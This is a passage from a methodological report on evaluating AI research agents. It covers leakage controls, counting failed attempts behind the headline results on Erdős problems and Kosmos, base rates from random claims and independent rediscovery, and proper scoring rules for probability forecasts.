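The control's error rose by 0.02 for reasons other than leakage. Subtracting this from the tested model's rise of 0.06 leaves an estimated 0.04 due to leakage. Adding that 0.04 to the tested model's measured error of 0.14 on the earlier questions gives a corrected error of 0.18.

The control can be less accurate overall, because the calculation uses only changes in error. But recent knowledge has to help it as much as it helps the tested model. A weak control makes little use of recent knowledge, so its error hardly changes, and the calculation counts the tested model's benefit from that knowledge as leakage. Zhang and Stadie got an apparent leak of 0.055 for Qwen3.5 when they used the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control. They found no significant leak with GPT-5, which they had chosen for its similar pattern over time.

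They then applied both methods to current models. Five models had done better on earlier questions by the usual check, but none showed significant leakage when compared with GPT-5. Although the full set held 1,646 questions, the comparisons could not reliably detect a leak smaller than about 0.05, so they could have missed one as large as that caused by sixteen news reports in the experiment.

They did find one sign of leakage, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They compared its answers on old questions with forecasts related models had made before the outcomes were known, and found a jump of 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. The estimate relies on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and a comparison with models from other companies gave a smaller jump that was not significant. The evidence is suggestive, but a team using GPT-5.5 for a replayed test should take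 it seriously.

Programming problems gave a clearer result. On a benchmark that dates each problem, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had a jump of about nine percentage points in the share of problems solved exactly at their own cutoffs, and no significant jump at the other model's cutoff.

These methods are harder to use on a research agent. Both depend on leakage stopping at the training cutoff, but an agent with web search can find later results for questions on either side of the cutoff. A team should measure the leak with search turned off, check the search tool separately, and run the control model in the same harness. Few teams will have hundreds of scientific results from the months around a model's cutoff, so most will detect only very large leaks.

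### InquiTree's drop after the cutoff

These findings change how one should read tests that report a drop after the training cutoff. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into interactive exercises. An agent sees a paper's topic, then repeatedly proposes what to investigate and how, and receives results from the paper, until it is ready to draw conclusions. A model then compares the agent's conclusions with those in the paper. All five models tested except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their cutoffs.

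Cui interprets this as evidence that current agents depend on familiar material and struggle with new science. But four out of five models also failed the check in Zhang and Stadie's test, where memorised outcomes could not have been the cause. An agent that has read the debates leading up to a 2024 paper will find that paper's next steps easier to guess than those of a paper from late 2025, even if it has read neither paper. The newer papers may also be harder. Cui acknowledges that contamination or missing facts could explain the drop and that the question needs stricter tests.

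DeepSeek-R1's steady score, the exception, is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that the model reasons equally well about new work, or that leakage and a difference in difficulty cancelled each other out. With 30 papers, at least one side of every comparison has 15 or fewer, so chance could also have affected the results. And neuroscientists often post preprints months before a journal publishes the paper, so some papers that count as unseen may have been in the training data, which would make the drop look smaller than it is.

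Cui's models could serve as controls for each other. The listed cutoff is June 2024 for OpenAI's o3 and January 2025 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If both models worked through papers that first appeared between July 2024 and the end of 2025, o3 would have seen none of them, while Gemini might have seen those from 2024. An equal drop in both models would suggest that the papers themselves or their recency caused it, and a larger drop in Gemini would suggest that it had memorised some of the earlier papers. The comparison would need far more than 30 papers, which would be expensive because people have to check each exercise.

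## Counting every attempt, not only the hits

An agent that has seen none of the answers can still build up an impressive record if it makes enough claims and readers hear only about the hits. Suppose an agent makes 200 claims, each with a 3% chance of a hit. The expected number of hits is 200 × 0.03 = 6, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.03)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998

The team therefore has a 99.8% chance of at least one success to announce, although 97% of the claims can be expected to fail. With only 23 claims, the chance would still be above 50%. The formula assumes that the claims succeed or fail independently. If many of them depend on the same idea, the expected number of successes is still six, but the team is more likely to get none or a dozen.

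Someone who hears only about six hits cannot tell this agent from one that made eight claims and got six right.

### Where the failures drop out

Failures can disappear at five points, often without any intent to deceive:

- Claims generated but not registered: the agent writes 1,000 ideas and the team registers the 200 it likes best. This is legitimate if the team says so, but the score then measures the agent and the team's judgement together.
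- Repeated runs: the team splits the 200 claims into ten runs of 20 and reports the best run. About 72% of the time, that run will have at least two hits, a rate of 10% or more.
- Choice of horizon: the team counts hits every three months and stops when the agent is furthest ahead of the comparison claims.
- Loose matching after the fact: if lenient judging raises the chance of a hit from 3% to 6%, the expected number doubles to 12.
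- Highlights: the paper describes the three most striking hits and leaves the rest to an appendix, or out altogether.

These effects compound. With lenient judging and a choice among ten runs, the team has a 70% chance of being able to report a hit rate of 15% or more, which is at least five times the true rate.

### A fixed list of Erdős problems

Mathematics is a good place to study unreported failures because a computer can check many proofs, which leaves less room to argue about what counts as a hit. In August 2026 OpenAI published "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). The blogger Willison (2026) noted that the company put the cost of each result at under $2,000 but did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it had solved one problem in twenty at $2,000 per attempt,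 each result would have cost $40,000, including the failed attempts.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list five faults of such announcements. The first four come from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, and they added the fifth:

1. Reporting bias: developers announce successes but not failures.
2. Costs: they often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing power they used.
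3. Human scaffolding: mathematicians may have guided the model, and outsiders can't see the prompts.
4. Contamination: much of the solution may already have been in the literature.
5. Comparison across models: nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems.

They address this with a fixed list of problems. Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 that were still open, he chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, no human help and no internet access. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

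A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved none. Because Astra solved only two, its true rate on similar problems could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. The other models may have solved none partly because AI systems had already solved a number of Erdős problems, so the ones that the older models could easily solve were probably gone before Bloom made his selection.

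Adamczewski and Bloom also left out a result because the attempt went over the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness underestimated spending by about half and let attempts exceed the limit. One of them disproved Erdős's problem 1, which dates from 1931, at a cost of $405. Counting it would have raised the score from two to three.

They report it separately, along with further attempts that had larger budgets or different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures for more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, so the two official hits were not luck. But it solved two others in only one of three attempts, so a single attempt would usually have missed them.

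Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the test, tracks solutions on its page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). By 29 October 2026, the page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. The solve rate is therefore 3%, 7% or 25%, depending on whose attempts are counted. Only the 3% figure is based on the same number of attempts at every problem.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

Many of the 17 solutions came from a single release. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000. The 372 are 9.3% of that total, but they include partial results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts full solutions at 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and solutions of special cases at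 another 27%. Full solutions are therefore 5.9% of the 4,000. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372, which is 3.9% of the 4,000. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

The release partly corrects the faults on Tao's list. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent, which leaves little room for human guidance, though OpenAI published the prompts for only ten. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing used for the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but that figure covers only the successes. If the model spent as long on each of the other problems, it used about 32 hours per result.

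Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a success rate of 45%. The October rate may be lower because the new problems were harder, so it doesn't show that the model got worse. OpenAI disclosed the 4,000 only afterwards, so readers have to trust the company's number. They wouldn't have to if a register required disclosure.

### What one problem means

Even a published denominator can be misleading. In May 2026 Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that an agent searching for formal proofs in Lean had resolved nine of 353 statements of Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

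Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the 353 statements include parts and variants of the same problem, and that the nine belong to seven problems. The agent unambiguously resolved four of those seven. It settled two of the three parts of a fifth and only a variant of a sixth.

The OEIS figure depends on an earlier selection. *OEIS Open* (2026) started with 2,649 conjectures and used Google's Gemini model to choose 500 that were interesting, not famous and "good candidates for automated theorem-proving". The researchers then dropped eight for technical reasons. The 44 solutions are 8.9% of the remaining 492 conjectures but only 1.7% of the original collection, most of which the agent never tried.

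Another figure, 13 of 700 Erdős problems, combines different kinds of success. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the 13 include cases where the AI found an existing solution in the literature. Some of the 700 had therefore already been solved, though the database listed them as open.

Choosing problems at random avoids the suspicion that someone picked easy or flattering ones. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints in a dataset called OpenConjecture. They drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each. Up to three OpenAI models worked on each conjecture in turn, and each later model received the earlier failed attempts. The first pass produced 82 proposed solutions, the second 26 and the third 17, which raised the share of conjectures with a proposed solution from 41% to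 63%. Reporting only the final figure would hide how much of it came from repeated attempts.

The final 125 consist of 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. The only reviewer of each solution was a new instance of the model that had produced it, and these reviewers accepted 84% of them. Many of the accepted counterexamples were trivial. One was a graph with a single point, which probably refutes the wording of the conjecture rather than its intended meaning. The 63% is best read as the share of conjectures for which the models offered an answer.

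| Test | Who or what chose the problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski and Bloom | One mathematician, for interest and difficulty | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | OpenAI | 372 of about 4,000, some only in part | 9% |
| Formal proof search, Erdős | Volunteers who had already written the statements in Lean | 9 of 353 statements | 3% |
| Formal proof search, OEIS | Gemini, partly for suitability | 44 of 492 | 9% |
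| Jenne and colleagues | Chance, among recent preprints | About 105 of 200, according to a model | 53% |

We cannot rank the systems by these shares, because the problems, budgets and checks all differ. A pass in OpenConjecture typically cost between $0.41 and $1.71, while an attempt at one of Bloom's problems cost up to $300. A conjecture from a recent preprint may also be one that only its authors have tried to prove.

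### The seven Kosmos discoveries

In empirical science, readers usually learn about the successes but not the number of attempts. Nusrat and Nusrat audited the radiation biology ideas of Kosmos, an agent that takes a research objective and a dataset, then analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) highlight seven discoveries by the agent. Three reproduce findings that scientists had already made and that Kosmos did not access during its runs. The other four are new contributions.

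The seven discoveries took more than seven runs. For three of them, Mitchener and colleagues mention preliminary runs that gave different results when the team prepared the data differently, but they don't show those results. They also warn that separate runs may not reach the same discoveries. In *Kosmos*, the developer's announcement, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) write that the company often runs the agent several times on one objective to sample different lines of research. This is a sensible way to use the agent, but it means readers need to know the number of runs to judge the highlighted discoveries.

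Each run also produces many findings, with an average report containing three or four "discovery narratives" of 25 claims each. At one report per run, seven runs would yield 21 to 28 narratives and 525 to 700 claims, from which the team chose seven discoveries. Scientists who checked 102 statements from three reports found 79.4% of them accurate. At that rate, 108 to 144 of the claims would be wrong. Interpretive statements were the least accurate, at 57.9%, which fits 11 correct out of 19. This figure is more relevant because a discovery usually depends on such an interpretation, though the sample is tiny.

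The three reproductions also depended on what Kosmos received. In the first, a laboratory had found that cooling protects the brains of mice from injury, and had measured molecules in the brains of cooled and uncooled animals. Kosmos received these measurements and was asked which changes might explain the protection. It concluded that the main change was in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The laboratory had reached the same conclusion in a manuscript that was still unpublished. The two analyses agreed almost perfectly on the size of the changes in the top 15 molecules (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit). But they used the same data, so this mainly shows that Kosmos calculated correctly. People had already designed the experiment, discovered the protective effect and decided what to measure.

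In the second, Kosmos used data on the conditions in which a laboratory made solar cells to identify humidity during heating as the most important factor. The published ranking covers five factors, so a blind guess would have matched its top factor one time in five. Kosmos also reported that one measure of performance fell as solvent vapour increased, which is better evidence of ability than the match because the researchers had not reported this and later confirmed it.

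The third concerned the wiring of nerve cells in five species. The human finding was public before the training cutoff, so the team repeated the run with older models and got the same main results. This is a good check for contamination, but Kosmos still received the data as the measures the original study had used, such as the number of connections per cell. When the researchers compared Kosmos's estimates with the published ones, they also excluded impossible negative values, which affected two of the eight datasets for each of two measures. They disclosed the exclusion, but it removed some of the agent's failures from the comparison.

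The reproductions are good evidence that Kosmos can get from a well-chosen dataset to its main conclusion, but weak evidence that it could have predicted the results or chosen the experiments. Testers can measure how much a dataset reveals about the result by giving it to specialists who don't know the result, as they would with background papers, or by running a standard analysis on it.

### What one discovery is worth

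A developer can reply that a correct proof is valuable no matter how many attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom agree, and published Astra's extra solutions for that reason. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's achievements in mathematics an "existence proof" that such systems can make highly significant contributions. The disproof of problem 1 settled a question open since 1931, even though it adds nothing to Astra's official score.

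The reply is right about the value of a discovery. But one success shows only that the agent can make one, and we need to count all its attempts to estimate how often it will make another and what that will cost.

The reply is also weaker where checking is expensive, as in biomedicine. If each of the 200 claims at the start of this section cost $10,000 to test, testing them all would cost $2 million, or about $333,000 for each of the six hits.

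Readers can still judge an agent's ability from a report that presents its best discoveries if the report also gives the figures in this table. The examples come from Adamczewski and Bloom's test.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the claims or problems came from, and who selected them | Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems |
| Number attempted, and runs per claim | 68, with one run each |
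| Limits on each run | $300 and 72 hours |
| Human help during the runs | None |
| Data and literature the agent received | Mathematics preprints up to 2022, no internet |
| Hits under the rules fixed in advance | 2 |
| Failures, and claims still untested at the horizon | 66 unsolved within the limits |
| Who or what checked the hits | A computer, using Lean |
| Total cost, including failures | About $20,000 |
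| Results left out, with reasons | Disproof of problem 1, which cost $405 |
| Attempts outside the test | Further runs, which brought the total to 5 solved and over $220,000 |

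## How many hits chance and independent rediscovery would produce

A complete list of attempts gives an accurate hit rate, but readers still need something to compare it with. They can use two base rates, which measure different things.

The chance rate is the share of comparable claims that come true no matter who makes them. If an agent's claims come true 18% of the time and random ones 17% of the time, the agent has shown no skill. The rediscovery rate is the share of findings that other researchers would reach by themselves within the horizon, and it is needed to judge whether the agent adds anything early. An agent could be right far more often than chance and still be of little use if other laboratories were about to publish the same findings.

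### Comparison claims

Comparison claims measure the first base rate. They have four common sources, and each rules out a different explanation for the agent's hits.

| Source of the comparison claims | What it means if the agent does better |
|---|---|
| Random pairings, such as a random drug with a random disease | Its hits are not just the number that any such claims would get |
| A popularity or trend rule, such as the drugs with the most recent papers | It does more than follow the crowd |
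| The same model without its tools | The tools and the harness contribute something |
| People given the same time and sources | It can do better than an expert's own effort |

Random pairings can be too easy to beat. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, looked for thermoelectrics, materials that turn heat into electricity. They trained a simple program on scientific abstracts to represent each word as a list of 200 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. They then took materials that had never appeared alongside words such as "thermoelectric" and ranked them by how similar their lists were to the list for "thermoelectric". They repeated this with cutoff years from 2001 to 2018, using only abstracts from before each cutoff, and counted how many of the top 50 materials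 appeared in later work on thermoelectrics.

Within five years, scientists were eight times as likely to have studied one of the program's top 50 materials as a random material with no earlier thermoelectric study. But most thermoelectrics need a band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the material cannot have, and a specialist would probably skip materials without one. Compared with random materials that have a band gap, the top 50 were only three times as likely to have been studied. This lower figure better measures what the program adds beyond basic knowledge of the field.

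A hit in this test means only that somebody studied the material, whether or not it worked. As separate evidence of quality, the program's ten best candidates had a computed power factor (one component of thermoelectric performance) 3.6 times the average for all candidates. Some hits may also be materials that scientists had already studied when the program predicted them. Tshitoyan and colleagues searched the wider literature by hand and found that papers outside the full set of abstracts had already reported on 48 of the first 150 materials predicted from that set.

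A popularity rule is harder to beat. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, replicated the thermoelectric test and built a rival program that uses only each paper's authors and the materials and properties it mentions. The program ranks a material highly if many chains of shared papers and authors connect it to the property. On energy materials it was about twice as precise as the text-based program. For Covid-19, 36–38% of its top candidates had entered clinical trials by the end of 2020, compared with 10% for the text-based program. A version without authors also did better than the text-based program on energy materials, so part of the gain came from dropping irrelevant words. Still, much of predicting what scientists will find seems to be predicting where they will look, and an agent that can't beat such a rule may have no skill beyond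 that.

Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, tried several kinds of comparison on one subject, the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system. Each method produced questions from papers published through 2020. GPT-4.1 then read later abstracts and judged whether researchers had engaged with each question and whether they had answered it.

| Source of the questions | Questions | Engaged with | Answered |
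|---|---|---|---|
| Random papers, with a fixed template | 125 | 73% | 11% |
| Most-cited papers, with a fixed template | 125 | 87% | 26% |
| Open questions copied from review articles | 49 | 92% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 125 | 96% | 15% |
| Program that finds conflicting results, with a fixed template | 125 | 77% | 25% |
| The same program, with GPT-4.1 writing the questions | 125 | 74% | 39% |

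Researchers engaged with 96% of GPT-4.1's questions, but they also engaged with 73% of the questions from random papers, so the 96% alone doesn't show remarkable foresight. They answered 15% of the model's questions and 11% of the random ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. The most-cited rule got more answers than the model did, though it had some hindsight because its citation counts included the years after 2020. A popularity rule should use the figures as they stood on the day of the claims.

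The last row pairs GPT-4.1 with a program that finds abstracts reporting opposite results about the same object, and the fourth row shows GPT-4.1 alone. The gap between 15% and 39% suggests that the program helps a lot, but the two sets of questions were not equally specific. Only 5% of the questions GPT-4.1 wrote alone named a particular object, compared with 95% of those it wrote with the program.

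Comparisons are also less affected by judging errors. When Mao swapped in the evidence for a different question, the judge still reported engagement 20% of the time. Such false positives inflate a single hit rate but largely cancel out when the same judge grades both sets. Two human annotators agreed only weakly on the labels (a kappa of 0.17), so the individual percentages are not very reliable. The last row's lead over GPT-4.1 alone is more reliable because it held under all three model judges that Mao tried.

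Mao's comparisons do not include people given the same amount of time. A replayed test could hardly include them, because specialists today already know what happened after 2020. Comparing agents with people therefore requires a live or sealed test. Gary Peltz's two picks for treating liver scarring allowed such a comparison, though a very small one.

### Kosmos's genes against random genes

When an agent analyses data, the comparison claims can be random analyses of the same data. Nusrat and Nusrat used this method to test a hypothesis from the agent Kosmos that the average activity of 12 genes in a prostate tumour predicts how soon the cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. In data on 248 patients, a standard test of the link gave a p-value of 0.007, which researchers would normally regard as strong evidence.

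That test checks whether the 12 genes predict recurrence at all. Nusrat and Nusrat tested whether they predict it better than 12 random genes, using 5,000 random sets. Random genes can do fairly well because the activity of many genes follows how fast a tumour's cells divide, and that rate helps predict recurrence.

The result depended on the measure. The hazard ratio describes how much the risk of recurrence rises with each unit of the score, and 37% of the random sets had an effect at least as large as that of Kosmos's genes. The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher score relapsed first, so guessing gives 0.5. Kosmos's genes reached 0.613, and only 1.7% of the random sets did as well. The concordance index is probably the better guide here, because a set of genes whose score barely varies between patients can have a large hazard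 ratio without separating the patients well.

Even the concordance index may overstate the agent's performance, because Kosmos had analysed this dataset, whereas Nusrat and Nusrat drew the random genes without using it. A program that tried 42 random sets on the same patients and kept the best would match or beat Kosmos about half the time. In a fair comparison, testers would give the simple rule the same data and as many tries as the agent, then score both on new patients.

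### Sixty predictions in astrophysics

In *Sibyl*, Rangelov reports a replayed test without comparison claims. A system of language models read papers from before 2015 on X-ray binaries, in which a neutron star or black hole pulls matter from a companion star, and wrote 60 predictions. Later papers confirmed 11 of them (18%) and refuted or weakened four. Another 22 were only partly testable, and nobody had tested the remaining 23. The fairly strict rules for a hit required the later result to point in the predicted direction and rest on data that did not exist before the cutoff.

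Without comparison claims, nobody can say whether 18% is high. Many of the predictions are about whether one quantity rises or falls with another, and where such a link exists, a coin toss gets the direction right half the time. The project lists random pairings and a blinded expert as future work.

The test also did not deal with contamination from training, although the predictions came from Anthropic's Claude models, whose training data run well past 2015. A second paper, also called *Sibyl*, describes an audit that found a separate problem, which was that material from after the cutoff had shaped some of the hypotheses. This affected four of the 11 confirmed predictions, and excluding them lowers the rate to 7 of 56, or 12.5%. Excluding them doesn't correct for anything the models remembered from training. A person also reviewed the system's work at two checkpoints, and an astrophysicist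 today knows many of the later results. Both papers call the findings preliminary.

Mao checked for the effect of training data by repeating the test with four cutoff dates, the last close to the end of GPT-4.1's training data. Researchers answered about 15% of the questions that GPT-4.1 wrote alone for the three earlier dates and 16% for the last. As discussed earlier, similar scores do not rule out a leak. The program that fills in a fixed template is a stronger control, because it contains no language model and so cannot have memorised anything.

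Suppose a team repeats the astrophysics test with 60 random pairings as comparison claims, and five of these come true. The agent's 11 hits put it ahead by 18.3% − 8.3% = 10 percentage points. The uncertainty of this difference depends on both hit rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and on the number of claims in each set, *n*₁ and *n*₂:

*standard error* = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

The standard error of the difference is 6.1 points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, runs from about −2 to 22 points. The agent could therefore be far better than random pairing or slightly worse, so 60 claims are too few. The team would need about 180 claims in each set for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 10 points, and more if several claims depend on the same idea.

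Adding only comparison claims takes less work but doesn't narrow the interval much. Even if the team knew the base rate of 8.3% exactly, the interval would still run from about 0 to 20, because most of the uncertainty comes from the agent's own 60 claims. A very small comparison set can still give a misleading base rate. In Mao's first round, researchers had answered none of the ten questions from random papers, so the estimated base rate was zero. With 125 questions, it was 11%.

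### How often scientists make the same discovery

The second base rate is that of multiple discovery, which Ione (1999) defines as two or more people independently, and often simultaneously, arriving at a similar theory or invention. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton collected more than 260 in 1961. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) points out that such lists suggest multiple discovery is not especially rare, but can't be used to work out its rate. They leave out discoveries that only one person made, so there is no denominator.

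In the late 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton studied these lists with Poisson models. If many people could make a discovery and each has a small, independent chance of doing so, the probability that exactly *k* of them succeed is

P(*k*) = *μ*ᵏ e^(−*μ*) / *k*!

where *μ* is the average number of discoverers. The formula makes it possible to estimate the missing single discoveries, because the ratio of triple to double discoveries should be *μ*/3. A list with 150 doubles and 40 triples, for example, gives a *μ* of 0.8. At that value, nobody makes 45% of the possible discoveries, one person makes 36%, and two or more people make the other 19%. About a third of the discoveries that anyone makes would then be multiple.

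This estimate is probably too high for ordinary research. Historians are more likely to notice a discovery made by three people than one made by two, which inflates *μ*. The lists also consist mostly of famous discoveries, and Clancy concludes in *How common is independent discovery?* that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that turn out to be big, but less common for the rest.

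In a survey that the sociologist Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, most academic scientists recalled that someone had anticipated their work at least once. Their answers covered a whole career, so the chance for any one project could be much lower. If each of a scientist's 30 projects has a 3% chance of being anticipated, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or 60%. Answers also depend on memory and on how similar two findings must be before a scientist feels anticipated.

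The best measurement of independent rediscovery comes from structural biology. Before publishing a protein's structure, scientists have to deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months. If two teams deposit structures of the same or a closely related protein before either becomes public, they almost certainly worked independently. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 such races, involving 5% of the 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017. A team's chance of losing a race between submission and publication was about 3%, but the 822 structural biologists they surveyed estimated it at 27% on average. Testers should therefore not rely on researchers' estimates of how soon somebody else would have found a result.

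Most other methods miss duplicates because the team that comes second may never publish. Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of similar papers that appeared at about the same time and were often cited together. Hill and Stein note that this method leaves out abandoned projects and pairs in which one paper received nearly all the citations. The Protein Data Bank is more complete because it releases every structure after a year, even if no paper appears.

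But even the Protein Data Bank has no record of teams that gave up before depositing anything. Teams that lost the race after collecting data but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost later. They often added more structures or shifted their paper towards the protein's function, so it no longer looked like a duplicate. The 5% is therefore a lower limit on how often two teams pursue the same structure.

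### From a yearly rate to a base rate

To use such figures, testers need the probability of rediscovery within their own horizon. Suppose other researchers would reach a particular finding at a constant *rate* per year. Divide the *time* until the horizon into *n* short periods. The chance of rediscovery in each period is about *rate* × *time* / *n*, so the chance that it happens in none of them is (1 − *rate* × *time* / *n*)ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches e^(−*rate* × *time*), which gives

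*chance of rediscovery* = 1 − e^(−*rate* × *time*)

At a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance over two years is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. The average wait is 1 divided by the rate, or ten years, so an agent that states such a finding today is ten years early on average. At a rate of 1 a year, the chance over two years is 86% and the agent is one year early on average.

The same conversion works for the results from structural biology. If the 3% chance of losing a race applies to a wait of four months, the rate is −ln(0.97) / (1/3), or about 0.09 a year, which gives 17% over two years. A wait of two months would give 31%, and a wait of six months would give 11%. With a four-month wait, the biologists' own estimate of 27% would give 85%.

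A team can estimate the rate for another field in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of finished projects from a record that includes the losers of races, such as confidential deposits or a journal's submissions.
2. For each project, note how long the result stayed private after the team had it. Once a result is public, nobody can be sure that a later one is independent.
3. Count how often an unrelated team published the same finding during that time.
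4. Divide this count by the total time for all projects.

Suppose a journal has records of 200 projects whose results each stayed private for six months, and other teams published eight of the findings during that time. That is eight cases in 100 project-years, or 0.08 per project per year. At that rate, other teams would publish about 15% of findings within two years. With only eight cases, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 7% to 27%.

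This estimate probably overstates the chance of rediscovery for an agent's newest ideas. The sample contains only questions that at least one team considered worth finishing, and perhaps nobody has started work on a claim that the agent wrote yesterday. Omitting abandoned projects makes the estimate too low, so the team running the test could ask a sample of laboratories which projects they dropped after seeing a competitor's paper.

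The rate also varies between claims. A second paper by Hill and Stein, *Race to the Bottom*, argues that the projects with the most scientific potential are the most competitive because they attract the most teams. If half of an agent's claims have a rate of 0.2 a year and nobody would ever reach the other half, the average rate is 0.1. Using that average makes little difference over two years, when others would reach 16% of the claims and the average would suggest 18%. Over ten years, they would reach 43%, while the average would suggest 63%. Testers should estimate separate rates for crowded and quiet topics, and avoid applying a rate from a few months of data to a much longer period.

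### The penalty on originality

The main objection to scoring an agent on later papers is that it rewards claims the field was about to make anyway. If the agent's claims stay sealed, every hit is an independent rediscovery, and an original claim that nobody else pursues counts as a miss even if it is true.

The number of hits can depend heavily on how soon other researchers would make the same findings. Suppose two agents each make 60 claims, 30 of them true. Other researchers would reach each of the first agent's true findings at a rate of 1 a year, and each of the second agent's at 0.05 a year. After two years, the first agent can expect about 26 hits and the second about three. But the second agent's true findings are on average 20 years early, so they may well be worth more.

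Sourati and Evans studied this trade-off by giving their program a setting from −1 to 1. Negative values favour hypotheses that scientists could easily think of, given what they have worked on and with whom. Positive values favour hypotheses that connect fields with few people in common. At 0, the program ranks hypotheses only by how plausible the literature makes them.

As the setting rose above 0, scientists published far fewer of the predicted findings, and for most properties the ones they did publish took longer to appear. During the period studied, they published none of the Covid-19 findings predicted at settings above 0.4, so a test based on later papers would have scored those predictions at zero.

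Sourati and Evans tested the quality of the unpublished hypotheses by scoring them with scientific models that do not depend on whether anyone has studied them. They used physics calculations for thermoelectrics and, for diseases, a measure of how closely a drug's targets and the disease are connected in a network of proteins. Such scores were available for about 45% of the properties. The average score held up until a setting of about 0.4, well after the publication rate had fallen. In some cases it was higher than the average for published discoveries. The most promising settings were between 0.2 and 0.3.

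This is good evidence that a test based on later papers can penalise plausible ideas for being unusual. It is weaker evidence that those ideas are true, because the scores come from calculations rather than experiments. A drug can be close to a disease in a protein network and still have no effect on patients. An agent may also have few hits simply because its other claims are wrong.

Direct experiments on a random sample of the untested claims can help distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that after two years other laboratories have confirmed 11 of an agent's 60 claims and refuted nine, leaving 40 untested. The team draws 20 of the 40 at random and pays a laboratory to test them. If six turn out to be true, about 12 of the 40 are probably true, with a 95% interval from roughly 6 to 18. The agent would then have made about 23 true claims, of which other laboratories confirmed 11,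 just under half, within the two years.

The laboratory has to choose which of the agent's untested claims to test at random, because a team that picks the most promising ones will overestimate how many of the rest are true. It should also test a random sample of the untested comparison claims, which are random pairings, without knowing which claims came from the agent. If six out of 20 claims in each sample prove true, the agent's untested claims were no better than chance, however original they looked.

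## Scoring probabilities and comparing AI with human forecasters

Counting hits gives the same credit for a claim the agent was 90% sure of as for one it thought unlikely. Forecasting tournaments account for confidence. Entrants state probabilities for the same long list of questions by a common deadline, and the organisers score everyone with one rule. A research agent can fit this format by giving two probabilities for each claim, one that somebody will test it and one that the result will support it if they do. Testers can score the first on every claim and the second on the claims that somebody tested.

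### Why honest probabilities score best

One common scoring rule, the Brier score, is the squared error that Zhang and Stadie used to measure leaks. Another is the logarithmic score. For a stated probability *p* and an outcome *y* (1 or 0), they are:

*Brier score* = (*p* − *y*)²

*logarithmic score* = ln *p* if the claim comes true, ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't

Testers average the scores over all claims. A lower Brier score is better, while a higher logarithmic score (closer to zero) is better.

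Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of coming true and the agent has correctly estimated this. The table shows the agent's average score for different answers. The last column uses a simpler rule, the distance between *p* and *y*, where lower is better.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
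| 30% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |

The honest answer gets the best Brier and logarithmic scores, but under the plain distance the agent would do best by claiming to be certain. For the Brier score, a little algebra shows that honesty always pays. If the true chance is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The agent cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only if it states *p* = *q*.

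The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most on confident mistakes. If a claim comes true, an agent that gave it a 1% probability gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one that gave it 0.01% gets almost the same score, 0.9998. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2, so a single mistake of this kind can determine who wins a contest scored by the logarithmic rule.

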